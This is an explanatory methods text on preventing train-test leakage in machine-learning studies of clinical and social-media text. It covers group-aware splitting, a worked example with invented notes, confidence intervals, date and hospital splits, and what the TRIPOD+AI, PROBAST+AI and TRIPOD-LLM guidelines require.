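Accuracy that exceeds the share of correct labels can also be a sign of leakage. Published accuracy on the document collection that Larson and Leach audited has reached 98.8 percent, yet they found that about 10.5 percent of its labels were wrong. Many of the errors followed a pattern that a model could learn, such as memos labelled as letters, so copies of test documents in the training data may not explain the whole excess.

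A statement that the data contain no duplicates is helpful only if the paper explains how the researchers checked. Duong and colleagues examined a revised brain-scan dataset whose curator had announced that it no longer had any overlap between training and test images. They found that 79 percent of the test images had a copy in the training set.

### How often do studies leave this out?

*Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, most of them about detecting depression from posts. It used PROBAST, a standard set of questions for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies. About 17 percent of the studies did not divide their data adequately into training, validation and test sets. Only 27.7 percent tuned their models properly, and 74.5 percent used measures suited to classes of unequal size.

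The 17 percent probably understates the problem, because it only covers whether studies had adequate separate sets. A study could pass that check and still have the same author or the same post in both sets. The share of depression studies with this overlap is unknown.

Reviews in other areas have looked more directly for patients who appear in both the training and test data. Saeb and colleagues did this for studies that used phones and wearable sensors. Duong and colleagues looked at seven recent brain scan studies that reported accuracies between 94 and 98.6 percent. Only one had split its data by patient, and none reported checking for duplicates.

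Overlap in a popular dataset can also affect many studies at once. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on their document collection, and 23 of them used only that collection to test document classification. Any study that uses the collection's standard split also includes its duplicates, even if the rest of the work is careful.

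## How should medical text be split so that the test stays independent?

Researchers can also use these searches to prevent leakage by running them before splitting the data. They then keep each group of related records in the same part of the split, and cut up, copy or reword texts only after splitting.

### The steps in order

1. Keep every identifier that could link two records: the patient or author, the source document and, for an altered text, the original it came from. Random code numbers are enough, so the file need not contain names.
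2. Link every pair of records that share an identifier or are near-duplicates.
3. Treat records as one group if links connect them, either directly or through other records.
4. Assign each whole group to the training, validation or test set, keeping the class proportions similar.
5. Remove altered texts from the validation and test sets, so that the scores come from original texts only.
6. Cut long texts into chunks. Augment and oversample only the training set, and calculate word weights from the training set alone.
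7. Repeat the overlap searches on the finished sets.

Suppose the task is to tell asthma from heart failure in these ten invented notes:

| Note | Patient | Source | Altered version of | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Letter 1 | | Asthma |
| B | 1 | Letter 2 | | Asthma |
| C | 2 | Letter 3 | | Asthma |
| D | 3 | Letter 4 | | Asthma |
| E | Unknown | Recording 5 | | Heart failure |
| F | Unknown | Recording 5 | | Heart failure |
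| G | 4 | Letter 6 | | Heart failure |
| H | Unknown | Unknown | G | Heart failure |
| I | 5 | Letter 7 | | Asthma |
| J | 6 | Letter 8 | | Heart failure |

The identifiers link A to B (same patient), E to F (two typists' transcripts of one recording) and G to H (an original and its altered version). The search for near-duplicates also links B to C, because the doctor pasted most of B into C, another patient's letter. B has to stay with both A and C, so all three form one group, even though A and C are about different patients and have little wording in common. The software must not treat "unknown" as a patient number, or it would wrongly link H to E and F.

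There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten notes for testing, and only ten of those ways keep each group of related notes together. A random choice would therefore separate related notes about 95 percent of the time. Of the ten acceptable choices, only one, notes D, E, F and I, gives a test set with two notes from each class and no altered text. The other six notes are for training.

With thousands of groups, a program can assign the largest first, placing each in the set furthest below its target for the classes in that group. The small groups then even out the differences. StratifiedGroupKFold in the scikit-learn library splits data this way, keeping groups whole and balancing the classes as well as it can.

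In the example, any extra heart-failure notes for training must come from G, H and J. If the drug name "furosemide" occurs in E and J, the word-weight formula should count it in one of the six training notes, not in two of all ten notes. Roth's experiments on tabular data suggest that counting mistakes like this barely change the score, but avoiding them takes no extra effort.

The last step can find related texts that the grouping missed. Boulila and colleagues grouped mental-health posts only by lineage, so reposts by different routes could still end up in different sets. Their final search found 22 test posts with a near-duplicate in the validation set, in addition to the few reposts that matched training posts. The validation matches matter too, because the researchers used that set to choose which models to combine. Linking near-duplicates before the split would have kept these posts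 together.

### Two studies that split before training

Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues (2025) describe a "split-then-balance" procedure in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying*. They merged 274,150 social-media posts in ten classes, removed identical posts and held back 20 percent of the rest. After this split, they brought each training class to about 2,400 posts by discarding posts from common classes and adding altered versions of posts to rare classes. The 6,000 test posts kept the original class proportions. The best model was 92 percent accurate but had a macro-F1 of only 0.76.

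Some overlap between the training and test data is still possible, because the researchers did not group posts by author and checked only for identical posts. They also took the validation set for their neural networks from the augmented training data. For personality disorder, augmentation had turned 714 posts into 2,387 records, so most validation records in that class probably came from the same original post as a training record. This doesn't inflate the test score, but it makes the validation score a poor guide to when to stop training.

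The test set contained only 20 posts about personality disorder. The published counts imply that the researchers sampled these from about 180 such posts they had held back. Testing on all the held-back posts would have given a much more reliable score for this class without taking any posts from training.

*A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026) grouped texts by question. Six language models each answered 30 typical patient questions five times in Polish and five times in English, and two dentists marked the harmful answers. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize harmful answers. Because the classifier read each answer together with its question, they kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split and in the same cross-validation fold.

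The classifier's weighted recall, which equals its accuracy, was 0.74 in cross-validation and 0.64 on the test set. Mysior and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of unseen questions, but the questions in each cross-validation fold were also unseen. They tried 16 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best cross-validation score, which may explain part of the drop. Chance may account for much of the rest, because the 420 test answers cover only about six questions.

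### The cost of a clean split

A clean split often leaves few test records in rare classes, because the test set excludes altered copies. Boulila and colleagues put 70 percent of their original posts in training and 15 percent each in validation and testing, which left 75 of the 500 schizophrenia posts for the test. The more common 80/10/10 split would have left 50. They also had to discard 33,759 altered copies whose originals were in the validation or test set.

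The table shows how uncertain a result is if a model recognizes 80 percent of the posts in a class:

| Test posts in the class | Recognized | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 75 | 60 | 70–87% |
| 500 | 400 | 76–83% |

The third row matches the real result, since the combined system recognized 60 of the 75 schizophrenia posts, while its three member models each recognized 57 or 58. Small differences like these can have a large effect on macro-F1. The combined system's macro-F1 was 0.021 higher than that of the single model that scored best on the validation set, and 71 percent of this gain came from the schizophrenia class. The average gain across the other three classes was 0.008.

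Grouped cross-validation makes better use of scarce data, because all 500 original schizophrenia posts would contribute to the score. The test stays independent only if researchers repeat the augmentation and every other training step within each fold, using only that fold's training data.

Repeating the whole procedure with different folds shows how much the score depends on the particular split. However, the repeats reuse the same posts, so they can't make up for a shortage of patients, and the spread of their scores is not a confidence interval. They also take a lot of computing time. Boulila and colleagues trained 12 models, each in 4 to 12 hours. Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation would have required 300 training runs, or 1,200 to 3,600 hours.

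A confidence interval also has to allow for related records within the test set. Suppose a test set has *n* records in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the model's results on two records from the same group. The test is then about as informative as one with this many independent records:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Mysior and colleagues' test set has 420 answers to six questions, or about 70 per question. If the correlation within each question were 0.1, those answers would be worth only about 53 independent ones. A practical way to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval is to repeatedly draw whole questions, with all their answers, at random and with replacement, recalculate the score each time, and take the middle 95 percent of the scores. With only six questions, even this interval would be unreliable.

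### When a template creates one huge group

Grouping similar notes can fail if a hospital uses the same template for many patients. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 notes contain the same long description of a normal examination, and the near-duplicate search links them all. Adding those patients' other notes could bring the group to 6,000. If the whole group goes into training, the test set has no notes with this template, although many of the notes the model later classifies in use will have it. If the group goes into the test set, only 4,000 notes remain for training.

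One solution is to search for near-duplicates with passages that occur in many patients' notes left out, but to keep those passages in the text the model reads. Two notes then count as near-duplicates only if the rest of their wording is similar. Grouping notes by patient number still keeps all of a person's notes on the same side of the split.

This doesn't work for automatic reports that consist almost entirely of standard text. If future reports will use the same text, researchers can reasonably split the data by patient, but they should report scores for templated notes separately from scores for other notes. Otherwise, thousands of easy reports could hide poor results on the notes that doctors write themselves.

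### Splitting by date or hospital

A split by patient tests a model on new people from the same place and period. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), an update of the PROBAST questions, classifies any test on part of the development dataset as internal validation. External validation requires participants whose data were not used to develop the model.

| Split | What the score estimates | What may still overlap |
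|---|---|---|
| By patient or author | Performance on new people in the same setting | Templates and local habits |
| By date | Performance on later texts | Patients and text pasted from their earlier notes |
| By hospital | Performance where the model has not been trained | Patients treated at both hospitals |

A split by date suits a hospital that will train a model on its existing notes and use it on next year's. It tests whether the model still works with new staff, forms and illnesses. For example, a model trained on notes from before 2020 would have had no examples of COVID-19. If a hospital stay spans the cut-off date, all its notes should go in either the training set or the test set. If the model is for new patients, the researchers should also remove from the test set any patient who has notes from before the cut-off, as Ramadan and colleagues did in their study of diagnostic codes.

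Splitting by hospital is better for software that other hospitals will use. Text from a single test hospital may be unusually easy or difficult to classify, so a study with data from several hospitals can hold out each in turn. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting medical prediction studies, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers who examine differences between hospitals or other clusters to report them. They also ask for the dates of the data, the number and location of the centres, and any differences in setting between the training and test data.

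Researchers can combine these splits, for example by training on older notes from two hospitals and testing on newer notes from a third. This is a demanding test, but it doesn't show whether a lower score comes from the new hospital or the later date.

Mysior and colleagues similarly held back 600 answers from two of the language models to test their classifier on answers from unfamiliar sources. These models had answered the same 30 questions as the others, so most of the questions were also in the training data. The test is therefore much less informative about new questions than about new models.

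### What splitting cannot fix

If nobody knows who wrote each text, researchers cannot ensure that a split keeps each author's texts together, so Boulila and colleagues' clean split may still have texts by the same person in both the training and test sets. Researchers who cannot recover missing author names from the original source can only report that the names are missing and look for another dataset with better records.

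Boulila and colleagues found a separate Reddit collection, SDCNL, that did include author names. They removed 83 near-duplicates of posts in their main dataset and split the other 1,808 posts into two halves with no shared authors. They used one half to adjust the models' confidence levels and the other to test their combined system, which had a macro-F1 of 0.723 for depression and suicidal ideation.

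The main dataset had no author names, so some people who wrote posts in SDCNL could also have written posts in the main training set. The F1 for suicidal ideation fell from 0.969 on the main test set to 0.718 on SDCNL, but that drop doesn't measure the effect of shared authors. Most posts in the main test set were about suicidal ideation, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve, and the two collections may also differ in how hard their posts are to classify.

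Splitting also cannot remove test texts from a language model's pretraining data. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, raises the concern that test data may not be independent when models are pretrained on vast amounts of public data.

Researchers who use such a model can instead test it on texts written after its last training date. This works only if they know that date and use a fixed version of the model, since a later version may have learned from newer texts. They should also check the new texts for old material, because people repost messages and doctors paste from earlier notes. A lower score on new texts doesn't prove that the model had memorized the old ones, as language and medical practice may have changed.

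The other option is to use texts that have never been public, such as notes from a hospital's records. These notes can still contain published templates or passages, but the model is unlikely to have seen them with their labels. The researchers should run the model on the hospital's own computers or make sure the company providing it will not train on the notes. Otherwise, the notes may not be a fair test of the model's next version.

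### What the reporting guidelines require

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items for studies that develop or test a medical prediction model. Researchers following its item on data use should describe whether and how they partitioned the data. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) adds that they should confirm that no leakage occurred. If the data contain several records per person, they should also confirm that no person's records are in more than one part, or explain how they handled the overlap. For cross-validation, they should state whether each person's records were all in the same fold.

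The expanded checklist also covers whether researchers filled in missing values separately for the training and test data. Its item on class imbalance covers why and how they used oversampling and SMOTE and whether they corrected the resulting probabilities, but not specifically whether they balanced the classes before or after the split. Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or test a model. A study could therefore satisfy the item on shared patients by describing a split that leaks.

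PROBAST+AI is for judging whether the methods were sound. Three of its questions about model testing bear directly on leakage:

- If researchers corrected for class imbalance, did they test the model on data without that correction?
- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage?
- If they used a resampling method such as cross-validation, did they repeat every step of model development within it?

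The answer to the first question would show whether the test set was oversampled, which is the cause of many near-perfect scores. The second question must be answered with evidence, so a paper that does not mention leakage does not pass by default.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends the reporting rules to language models, including those that classify text. Researchers must give the dates of the oldest and newest texts in both the development and test data, as well as the model's version and last training date, so a reader can check whether the test texts are newer than the model. If a developer has not published these details, the researchers only have to say that they are unavailable. None of the checklist's 50 subitems mentions leakage by name.

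The checklist items and questions in these three guidelines do not mention near-duplicates, altered copies or chunks of the same text. A study could truthfully report that no patient was in both the training and test sets and still have leakage from copied text. To rule this out, readers also need to know how the researchers grouped the records, how large the biggest group was, what similarity threshold they used and how many test texts the final search flagged.

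Many papers lack even basic information about leakage. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review about a pregnancy complication, omits a full assessment with the newer version of PROBAST because many of the studies did not report details such as safeguards against leakage. The reviewers expected such an assessment to reflect missing information more than demonstrated bias.
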